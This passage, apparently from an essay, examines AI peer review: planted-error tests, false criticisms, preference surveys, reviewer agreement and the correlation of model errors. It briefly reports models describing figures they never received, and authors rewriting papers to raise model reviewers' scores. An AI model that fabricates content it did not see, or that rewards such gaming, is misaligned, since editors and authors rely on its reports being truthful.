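Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and had twelve systems review them, though one reviewed only the astrophysics papers. Some errors misreported what a cited paper had found. Others affected numbers or mathematics, and a "general" group included abstracts that contradicted the body of the paper. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a changed sign on a minor term in an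 equation, to blatant, such as percentages adding up to more than 100. The preprints appeared after the models' training ended, so no model could have seen the originals during training.

Some of the systems were ordinary models given a one-sentence instruction to write a referee report as if for a journal. Others received a 978-line prompt explaining what to check and how. Claude Code is an agent that lets the model Claude open files, run code and fetch papers. Skepthical, which the team built, runs separate checks on citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems, and combines models from three companies. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that some of these systems found in the astrophysics papers.

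| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 8.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 40.7 |
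| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 36.7 |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 8.9 | 42.2 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an editor who is told only that "AI" checked a paper learns very little. For some systems, the instructions matter nearly as much. Claude Code used the same model and tools with both prompts, but it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the papers with the long prompt and none with the short one. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot and asks for a report probably gets results closer to those from the short prompt.

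Citation errors were the hardest category to detect in astrophysics. Skepthical did best on them because it has to retrieve and read the cited papers. Claude Code could have done this but never did. In machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature better, several systems caught more than half of the citation errors without retrieving anything. Detection rates across all categories were also higher in machine learning, at 81.1% for GPT-5.5 with the long prompt and 76.7% for Skepthical.

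OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine learning conferences, found almost no mistakes, even in machine learning papers. A model that small might have failed however it was trained, but the result suggests that a system can learn to write like a reviewer without learning to find mistakes.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found the first batch too easily, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting important sentences. GPT-5.5 then found 71 of the 100, and the worst system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. All the systems together found 93. But GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some of the comments that didn't identify planted errors must concern real problems already in the papers, but Litvak did not check how many were wrong, and someone would have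 to read about 50 comments per paper to find out.

On these numbers, a strong model with good instructions finds a much larger share of planted errors than one human reviewer did in the medical experiments, and perhaps as large a share as three reviewers together. The comparison is loose because Biswas, Zubeldia and Litvak gave their altered papers only to models, and astrophysicists might do better on astrophysics papers than medical reviewers did on trials. Models also helped create the errors and judged whether the reports had found them. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, a human checked the judgments about detection for only one paper. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests, and those may find more of the errors.

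### What models miss

All seven errors that no system found in Litvak's test were omissions. For one of them, Litvak removed a paper's statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked. To notice that the statements are missing, a reader has to know what a paper of this kind should contain. Real reviewers missed four-fifths of the reporting deficiencies in the study of randomised trials, though Litvak may be right that a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statements.

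Language models also review figures poorly. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) examines 1,445 model-written reports on 31 papers in which a figure conflicts with something else in the paper. The models often mentioned the flawed figure but rarely identified what was wrong with it. Among 637 near misses, 82.1% did not concern the faulty element of the paper. A reader who skims such a report could easily conclude that the model had checked the figure. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that giving models the figures along with the text slightly raised the scores they awarded and reduced the number of errors they detected. The models also described figures they had not received.

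Some flaws do not appear in the manuscript. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden methodological failures in two AI research systems. Audits that used only the manuscripts were 53.7% accurate on a balanced set of cases, barely better than chance. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the auditors could also use files from the research process. Human reviewers who see only the manuscript have the same problem. Journals might therefore improve soundness more by asking for code and data than by debating who should read the manuscript, and a model could go through those files much faster than a volunteer.

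Planted errors may also be poor stand-ins for real ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from AI conferences. They had a model map each paper as a network linking its main claims to the supporting evidence and details, then placed contradictions at different distances from a main claim. Reviewing systems caught a larger share of the contradictions close to a main claim, which is encouraging because those do the most damage. But human raters who read 50 of the contradictions judged that 34% did not follow coherently from the surrounding sentences, so clumsy editing may have made some of them easier to catch.

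None of these tests covers a case like Lord Rayleigh's hydrogen experiments, which physicists disbelieved without being able to fault the method. An experimenter cannot easily insert that sort of error into a paper, because it isn't in any particular sentence.

### False alarms and harsh verdicts

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their systems on unaltered copies of the same papers. They report the share of each system's criticisms that were clearly false, which differs from the false-alarm rate defined above. A system could make a false criticism of every sound paper and still score well if it also made many true ones. Skepthical, for instance, raised 106 criticisms of the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and the judges classed three of them (2.8%) as clearly false, so at most three papers received a clearly false criticism. The judges either confirmed the remaining criticisms or could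 not settle them, so the unaltered papers evidently had some problems of their own.

For every system except two small open models, fewer than 9% of criticisms were false in astrophysics, and for most, fewer than 10% were false in machine learning. Criticisms of mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, the judges found 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Editors should therefore be most skeptical of a model's criticisms of mathematics, even though models detect planted mathematical errors rather well. The test also left out tentative or debatable criticisms, which an author still has to answer.

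AI reviewers that make fewer criticisms may be right more often. *CMU Paper Reviewer* compares a tool built at Carnegie Mellon University with two public alternatives on 78 papers, measuring precision, the share of criticisms that counted as good ones. The Carnegie Mellon tool made 4.7 criticisms per paper, with a reported precision of 95.5%. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer made 11.1 with a precision of 59.8%, and OpenAIReview made 18.6 with a precision of 57.6%. The Carnegie Mellon tool's makers ran the comparison and have an interest in the result, but many authors would probably accept a shorter review if it were more accurate.

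Models' verdicts on papers can be severe. Hamroun (October 2026) gave 200 published articles to four models, and 75.6% of the verdicts were harsh. That figure isn't necessarily a false-alarm rate, even though journals had already accepted the articles. Detection rates for planted flaws ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%.

But acceptance is weak evidence of soundness if the typical reviewer misses two-thirds of the major errors. A sound paper can also get a harsh verdict because it is dull or badly organised. So some of the harsh verdicts were surely fair. Flaws in the published articles can hardly explain all of them, though. Even if half the articles deserved a harsh verdict and the models gave one to all of those, about a third of the harsh verdicts would still be undeserved.

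A more useful question is whether a model's verdict depends on the paper. An experimenter could test this by giving the model the same article with and without a serious planted flaw. If the model is equally harsh both times, an editor learns nothing from its harshness, however many articles are actually flawed.

Verdicts seem to depend heavily on the model. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes an experiment in which three open models read articles from eight journals and answered whether they contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. DeepSeek R1 70B answered yes less often for at least one journal, *Humanities*, where it reported clear errors in 58% of the articles on which it gave a yes or no. The choice of model made far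 more difference than the choice of journal. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, on the other hand, reports inflated scores from models that failed to detect errors. An editor would need to know how harsh or lenient a model's verdicts usually are before drawing conclusions from its verdict on one paper.

The reliability version of the erosion argument claims that only human skill can find a paper's errors. This looks false for errors that a reader can point to in the text, provided a strong model has careful instructions. It is much harder to say whether models fault sound work more often than human reviewers do, because researchers have hardly measured how often humans do it. The argument is stronger against careless delegation, since the same model can miss most errors when its instructions are poor.

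### Which reports people prefer

Many comparisons of human and model reports ask people which reports are better instead of counting errors. The survey at AAAI-26 drew 5,834 responses from authors and committee members, who rated individual reports on a scale from −2 to 2. Biswas and colleagues found that AI reports did better than human reports on six of nine criteria, with the largest gaps in average rating for identifying technical errors (0.67) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents also thought AI reports were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (a gap of 0.38), contain technical errors of their own (0.22), and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

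A reviewer who comments on nearly everything would get ratings like these, because they would find more real errors but also report more false ones and dwell on minor points. *PRISM* considers it a serious failure when a review buries a critical flaw under trivial complaints. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) identifies the appendix as one place where models may look for such complaints.

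In the survey, which was voluntary, authors liked the AI reports more than committee members did. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed the AI report had found something a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Committee members seem to have found the reports useful, but only 13.8% said the report had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

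*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of models. It uses 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a service founded at Harvard that pays outside experts to comment on researchers' drafts before they go to a journal, and the 134 reports that the experts wrote between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their report as high or very high quality, and former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reports were among the best they had seen. These reports allow a fairer comparison with models than careless human reviews would.

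Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a report on each manuscript using the same guidelines as the human experts and no tools. In a second version, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared the human and AI reports without being told which was which. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that it chose the AI report every time. Three former editors of major journals also compared reports, unaware that a model had written one of each pair, and chose the AI report in 26 of 30 judgements. That is too few judgements to show how large the advantage is, but the result is too lopsided to put down to chance. King and Worthington found no fabricated sources in the AI reports, and found incorrect claims about a third as often as in the human reports.

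Two smaller comparisons point in opposite directions. Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) compared reports on 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) had two editors rate reports on 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which were AI-written. The editors rated the reports from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. These results can both be true, because the first study compared what the reports contained while the second compared editors' ratings, and a report can make fewer points and still read better. The choice of model may also matter, since models differed widely in tests with planted errors.

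People may prefer some reports for their fluency, since models write smooth and well-organised text. In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) took 674 human reports and 4,044 versions that language models had reworded without changing the judgements or arguments. They scored these on 29 measures of report quality, all of which use a model as judge and are meant to capture content. The reworded reports received significantly different scores on 23 of the measures, so those measures partly reflect wording. Rewording raised one overall score by 5.6 points out of 100 but lowered a rating of analytical depth by 1.2 points on a ten-point scale.

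King and Worthington anticipated this objection. They had the human reports rewritten in the AI's style and, separately, compared only reports of similar length. The AI reports still did better in both cases. Fluency alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and it is an even weaker explanation for the AI reports' lower rate of incorrect claims.

Usefulness to authors is a more likely explanation. RapidPeer tells its experts to be comprehensive and help the author revise, rather than concentrate on whether the paper meets a particular journal's standard. A model can examine every part of a long manuscript in detail, which gives it an advantage when the task is to give thorough advice. Turner similarly argues that the result supports using models to improve papers but leaves publication decisions to an accountable editor.

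A report can make twenty accurate suggestions and still miss the one flaw that makes the paper unsound, and an author may well prefer it to a blunt paragraph that names the flaw. King and Worthington checked reviewers' claims against the manuscripts, which tests accuracy more directly than asking for a preference. That check can show that a reviewer misread the paper, but it cannot reveal a flaw that neither reviewer mentioned, and nobody had planted flaws in the manuscripts. They also did not measure whether authors' revisions made the papers better. Their study and the planted-error tests therefore complement each other, and the obvious next experiment is to give paid experts and current models the same manuscripts with planted errors.

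### Proofs that a computer can check

In parts of mathematics, a computer can establish that a proof is sound without any reviewer judging the argument. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof, which he had worked on with Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, too many for any panel of referees to read (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement,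 and several separately written programs accepted the proof. People still had to judge the short formal statement and the checking tools, but not the argument. Biologists and psychologists have no equivalent, because no program can confirm that a sample was representative or that a questionnaire measures what it should. Even in mathematics, the guarantee covers only what is in the code. OpenAI had announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with an accompanying Lean proof. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that this Lean proof did not correspond to the written one.

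## Agreement among reviewers and the value of independent judgement

When no program can check an argument, journals ask several people to read the paper and hope that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends partly on how good each reviewer is and partly on *independence*, the degree to which the reviewers' errors are unrelated. If every reviewer on a panel used the same model and it missed the same flaw each time, science could be worse off even if the model found more flaws than any single reviewer. But human reviewers disagree so often that their verdicts can look random, so it isn't obvious how much their independence is worth.

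### How little reviewers agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce. If two reviewers agree on a share *a* of papers, and chance alone would make them agree on a share *c*, then

kappa = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts. Reviewers for the two biomedical journals that Zuckerman and Merton discussed agreed 75% of the time, against 62% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.34. That is about twice the mean of roughly 0.17 that Bornmann and colleagues (2010) found when they pooled studies of journal reviewing. If chance would produce agreement on half the papers, a kappa of 0.17 means that reviewers agree on 58.5% of them.

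Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can understate how much people agree when nearly all their answers are the same. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked pairs of scientists whether individual criticisms of a paper were correct. The scientists agreed on 85.8% of the criticisms, but kappa was only 0.28 because they judged most criticisms correct, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

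The best evidence about whole decisions comes from NeurIPS. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 10% of the submissions to two separate committees. Their successors ran a variant in 2021, reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The committees disagreed on 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026). Most of the agreement was on papers to reject. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half in both years.

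The 2021 figures are consistent with each committee accepting about 23% of its papers. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35% of the papers and rejected 77% of each other's choices. The real committees did much better than chance, with a kappa of about 0.35, but a large share of the accepted papers still got in because of the committee they happened to get.

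Annual submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but decisions did not become noticeably more arbitrary. *The Review Lottery* also found no significant trend in the noisiness of ICLR scores between 2017 and 2025. However, its test for a change after 2023, when models came into wide use, had almost no chance of detecting one.

### Noise or different expertise

One explanation for reviewers' disagreement is *review noise*, the part of a score that does not reflect the paper's quality. Some reviewers are harsh or tired, and some dislike the topic. Another is that reviewers know different things, so a statistician objects to the test while a chemist objects to the reagent. Replacing the panel with one consistent model would be an improvement if the disagreement were all noise, but it would lose knowledge if the disagreement came from expertise.

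There is good evidence that reviews are noisy. Cortes and Lawrence returned to their data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and used a simulation to trace the inconsistency to subjectivity in reviewers' assessments. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), Liu, Guo and colleagues went through the reports from the 2021 experiment claim by claim and found that 18.2% of the concrete criticisms they checked were clearly refuted by the paper under review. A model made those judgements from the final version of each paper, and authors may have fixed the problems by then, so the reviewers were probably wrong less often than this figure suggests.

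The same reports also contain evidence that reviewers have different expertise. Liu and colleagues estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the distinct issues that an ever larger pool of reviewers would eventually raise. Only 34.3% of reviewers' claims also came up in the other committee. For 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that a second reviewer made the same criticism only 25.8% of the time. Reviewers who seldom repeat one another are still contributing more than noise if they are usually right, and the scientists who checked these criticisms judged 92.3% of them correct for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79.1% for the worst.

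Differences in reviewers' expertise can make decisions noisy when panels are small. Suppose a paper has one serious flaw that only a statistician would spot. A panel with a statistician rejects the paper and a panel without one accepts it, though nobody has reviewed badly. Making the reviewers agree would hide this problem without solving it, but adding reviewers or choosing them better would help.

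Liu and colleagues suggest a way to use models for this while leaving the verdict to the reviewers. A model checks every paper against a list of common criticisms, and the reviewers see the results before they judge. In a simulation with models as the reviewers, the checklist reduced the mean squared error of three-reviewer panels by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on ICLR papers. Error is the distance from the average judgement of a large pool of unaided reviewers, so it doesn't capture flaws that the whole pool would miss. Liu and colleagues also warn that a shared checklist can draw reviewers' attention away from what only they know.

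### What independence is worth

The classic argument for asking several people is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has a right answer, that voters are right more than half the time on average, and that their votes are independent. Under these assumptions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of nine 90%. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, which is worse than one reviewer.

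Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2022), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, use this reasoning to argue that open review by many readers would sort papers better than a journal's one to three referees. They argue that anyone who thinks peer review selects good papers must already accept that reviewers do better than chance and roughly agree on what makes a paper good. More reviews per paper need not mean more work, because public reviews would accumulate, whereas journals now normally ignore reports from journals that have already rejected the paper. In their earlier case against review before publication, Heesen and Bright treated the sorting of papers as a neutral factor. The jury theorem makes it a point in favour of their proposal if enough readers come forward to review, but Arvan and colleagues admit that the evidence that readers would do so is anecdotal.

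A conference that pays less than a dollar for a model's report could easily collect twenty on every paper. The theorem also supports doing this, but only if the reports are independent, and twenty runs of one model may all make the same mistake.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much is lost. Suppose that *n* reviewers score a paper, that their errors have the same variance *v*, and that the errors of any two reviewers have correlation *r*. The error in their average score then has variance

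(*v* / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If the errors were independent, the average of *m* scores would have an error variance of *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers to which the panel is equivalent:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors | 3 reviewers count as | 5 count as | 10 count as | Upper limit |
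|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, an editor who goes from three reviewers to ten gains about a third of an independent opinion.

Accuracy matters as well as independence, but the formula compares panels whose members are equally accurate. Three models with a correlation of 0.5 do as well as three people with a correlation of 0.2 if each model's error variance is 30% lower than each person's. If models are much more accurate than people, science could lose some independence among reviewers without getting worse judgements. A critic who objects to model reviewers because their errors are correlated therefore has to show that the correlation is high enough to outweigh any advantage in accuracy.

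### How alike models' reports are

Baumann and colleagues argue that models agree too much, which they call a "hivemind effect". They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR 2026 papers and converted each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its wording and subject matter. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between reports on the same paper averaged 0.882 for the models and 0.811 for the human reviewers. The gap was wider when they compared only the weaknesses and questions, at 0.835 for the models and 0.658 for the humans, so it doesn't come from similar summaries of the paper.

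Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that two reports can use similar language but make different criticisms. The models also worked from a single prompt, which fixed the format and the headings. Some of their phrases recurred often, such as "how does the method handle", which appeared in Claude's reports on 21.7% of the papers. No such phrase appeared in even 1% of the reports that ICLR received from its reviewers, including those that a classifier labelled as AI-generated.

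Comparing the criticisms themselves avoids this problem. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another and had a model judge whether the two made the same point. They matched in 20.9% of pairings between two models, 5.1% of those between a model and a person, and 3.4% of those between two people. The sixfold difference overstates how much more the models agreed than people did, because longer lists lower the match rate, and the models could make at most five criticisms while human reports averaged 8.8. Two identical lists of four points match in 4 of 16 pairings, or 25%, while two identical lists of nine match in 11%. Compared with those rates, the human reviewers shared roughly a third of their points and the models shared most of theirs.

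Reports at real venues are also becoming more alike. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) had a model list the problems raised in each report and group those that matched. The overlap between two reports on the same paper, measured as a share of the shorter list, rose from 12.0% at ICLR 2026 to 21.3% at ICLR 2027. Within the same paper, overlap was 4.5 percentage points higher when a detector had flagged both reports as containing AI text than when it had flagged neither. When Gusev had a model rewrite old human reports without changing their content, overlap rose by less than one percentage point, so similar wording explains only part of the gap.

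These figures don't prove that models caused the rise. Overlap between unflagged reports rose too, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because some reviewers took their points from a model and wrote them up themselves. Authors have also lost less than the near-doubling of overlap suggests. Three ICLR reports on a paper together raised 19.9 distinct problems in 2026 and 19.0 in 2027, and the third report still added more than five that the other two had missed.

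### What correlated scores mean

Baumann and colleagues also found that the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. The formula for the effective number of reviewers uses the correlation of *errors*, which may differ from 0.49 because scores can also agree when they are right. If a share *s* of the variation in scores reflects quality and the errors have correlation *r*, then the scores have correlation *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*. A value of 0.49 could mean that about half of the variation reflects quality and the errors are independent, or that none of it does and the errors have a correlation of 0.49.

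A model agreed with a human reviewer about as well as another human did, and the agreement was weak in both cases. The correlation between model and human scores was 0.15. The correlation between two human scores was 0.14 on the same 60 papers and 0.18 across the whole conference.

These numbers allow a rough test of the shared-signal explanation. If models and people were all tracking the same quality with independent errors, the correlation between a model's score and a person's should be the square root of 0.49 × 0.14, or about 0.26. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with people's at 0.26, but Claude's did so at only 0.12. So the two models probably share something that human reviewers don't. It might be a bias or a real feature of the papers that people overlook, but 60 papers are too few to be confident about either.

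In further evidence against the models, Baumann and colleagues found that human scores were better than the scores in AI-generated reports at predicting which papers ICLR 2026 accepted. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the 8,015 papers with at least one report of each kind, the AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores.

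Much of this gap arises because the human average usually included more reports and was therefore less noisy. Papers had about four reports each, and only a fifth of all reports were AI-generated. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reports of each kind, the gap shrank from 0.112 to 0.047. Human scores also influenced the decisions they were used to predict. So did AI-generated reports, which reviewers had submitted in the ordinary way, but area chairs may have given less weight to reports that looked machine-written. The remaining gap shows which reports the area chairs followed, which is weak evidence about which reports were right.

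### One taste across all of science

The more serious worry concerns many journals at once. Human reviewers' biases differ and partly cancel out when an editor combines several reports. Baumann and colleagues argue that a model's biases would be the same wherever reviewers used it. They draw on work by economists and computer scientists on "algorithmic monoculture". In that work, decisions can become worse overall when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, even if each decision looks reasonable by itself. Longino's demand for critics who do not share one another's assumptions leads to the same worry.

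Suppose a good paper has a 40% chance of being wrongly rejected by any one journal. If the journals' errors are independent, the chance that three in a row reject it is only about 6%. If all three rely on the same model, and it judges the paper the same way each time, resubmitting doesn't help and the chance stays at 40%. Unusual papers would suffer most, because they depend on finding the one editor or reviewer who sees their point.

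Independent errors also help bad papers. A weak paper with a 20% chance of acceptance at each journal has a 49% chance of getting into at least one of three. If the journals all used the same model, resubmitting the paper would no longer help, but a good paper that the model misjudged would also be rejected everywhere. Unless the model is very accurate, that seems the greater harm, because readers can criticise a bad paper once it is published but can't easily notice a good one that never appeared. Authors could also tailor their papers to a single model. Baumann and colleagues found that automated rewriting raised papers' scores from several models.

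### Can different models restore variety?

Using several models, varying their instructions, or mixing them with people might make reviews more independent. The least encouraging evidence comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. Changing the wording or adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced the number to 1.9. Choosing one model from each developer didn't help either, and the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from competing companies. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors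 had been independent.

Kohli estimates that panels of people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same tasks. That comparison favours people, since other people's opinions defined the right answer. Judging sentences is also very different from reviewing a paper, and the models were older than those reviewers use now.

Tests with planted errors are more relevant and more encouraging. In the astrophysics papers that Zubeldia and colleagues altered, Claude Code with the long prompt was best at finding errors in numbers and Skepthical was best at finding errors in citations, so systems that work differently can be strong on different kinds of error. The detection rates don't show how often two systems missed the same error. Litvak's results give more direct evidence, since the best system missed 29 planted errors and other systems caught 22 of those.

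Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that one model made about 27% of the criticisms that human reviewers had made, and three models from different companies together made 46%. Three independent models would have made about 61%, and three identical ones 27%. Using several companies' models therefore restores some variety, but a good deal less than the same number of independent models would.

The design of a reviewing system also affects how much its reviews differ. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system of cooperating models whose repeated reviews scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees and only 0.01 to 0.02 for models trained to write reviews. Its developers suspect that separate runs differ because they follow different paths through the literature. Such variety is useful because each run may draw on information the others lack.

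Giving models personas is a less convincing remedy. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), models told to be, for example, permissive or critical often disagreed strongly with the others. But such instructions change how readily a model approves a paper without giving it any new knowledge, so an editor could produce the same disagreement by adding random numbers to the scores.

Variety may also shrink if developers train new models on reports that older models wrote. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) describes experiments in which such training clustered the ratings more closely and made reports on the same paper more similar. The experiments covered only two rounds of training and one family of models, and the paper does not present this loss of variety as inevitable. Still, anyone who trains a model on ICLR's public reports now has to deal with the fifth that the classifier labelled as AI-generated.

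The evidence best supports panels that mix human reviewers and models. A model repeats a human reviewer's criticisms only slightly more often than another human does (27.1% against 25.8%), so replacing one of three people with a model reduces the variety of criticisms only slightly. Of the models' criticisms, 26% were ones no human reviewer had raised, and experts judged 81.8% of those correct. Replacing the second and third people reduces variety more, because additional models largely repeat the first.

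An editor can put one model on each panel only if they know which reports come from models. When reviewers privately delegate their reports to models, nobody controls how many of a paper's reports come from models. Of the 14,174 ICLR 2026 papers in Baumann and colleagues' analysis of decisions, 8,108 had at least one report that the classifier labelled as fully AI-generated, and for 93 of those papers every report was labelled that way.

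## Judging whether a paper matters

Reviewers who agree that a paper is sound may still disagree about whether it is worth reading. A rough first experiment that starts a new line of research can matter more than a careful measurement that answers a question no one was asking. Journals and funders have limited space and money, so they also ask reviewers to judge merit. According to the merit version of the erosion argument, this takes a working researcher's sense of what is plausible, valuable and original, which a model lacks.

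### Why merit differs from soundness

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten common reviewing criteria by whether anyone can establish the right answer at the time of the decision. A reviewer can check fairly reliably whether a paper reports everything it should, and can partly check whether it is sound. For novelty and significance, Wang and colleagues hold that no reliable answer exists yet. Novelty depends on how much of the literature the reviewer knows and on what counts as more than a trivial advance, and significance depends on what happens later. A model trained on old reviews learns what reviewers thought of papers, which may differ from how much the papers turned out to matter.

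*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) suggests that many reviewers know enough about methods to assess rigour, while assessing originality and significance may require close knowledge of one field.

Even experts with the same knowledge and the same standards can disagree about merit. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, explained why in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). He listed five values that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency with itself and with other accepted theories, broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. Scientists who share all five can still disagree about how a value applies to a particular case, or about which matters more when two conflict. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) recalls Kuhn's example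 of Copernicus's model of the solar system, which was simpler than the Earth-centred one but at first less accurate and less consistent.

No rule sets how much each value should count, and the weights can decide the outcome. Suppose one paper deserves 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for fruitfulness, and another deserves 5 and 8. A reviewer who gives accuracy 70% of the weight prefers the first paper, by 6.8 to 5.9. A reviewer who gives fruitfulness 70% prefers the second, by 7.1 to 5.2. Neither reviewer has made a mistake. A model that scores papers also weights these values somehow, but nobody chose the weights and the score doesn't reveal them.

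Kuhn thought science benefits from this kind of disagreement. If all scientists followed one formula, they would all take up a new theory at once or all ignore it. Because they differ, a few can work on an unpromising idea long enough to find out whether it is any good.

### How panels decide what excellence means

The sociologist Michèle Lamont studied how evaluators settle such disagreements. For *How Professors Think* (2009), she interviewed members of panels that award fellowships and grants in the social sciences and humanities, and watched some of them at work. Panellists agreed that they were looking for excellence but meant different things by it. Historians largely shared a view of what good work looks like, while many literary scholars doubted that a common standard existed. To reach decisions, panellists followed unwritten rules, such as deferring to whoever knew the applicant's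 field and judging a proposal by the standards of its own discipline. They also bargained, and sometimes changed their minds about what made a proposal good.

Critics of delegation can draw two claims from this. The weak claim is that models predict merit badly, which could stop being true if models improve. The strong claim is that a community's deliberation partly creates merit, so a model could only imitate that deliberation, just as even a perfect prediction of a jury's verdict doesn't convict anybody. On this view even a flawless model would be no substitute, because researchers would have stopped deciding what they value.

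The strong claim is plausible for part of merit. Whether a medical field should care more about cheap treatments or about the mechanism of a disease depends on what its members and the public want, and can't be settled by facts about a paper. Longino's condition that a community's standards stay open to criticism also gives researchers a reason to keep arguing about those standards. But communities can be wrong about merit. Biologists overlooked Gregor Mendel's experiments on inheritance for more than thirty years, which could only have been a mistake if the importance of the work did not depend on their opinion of it at the time.

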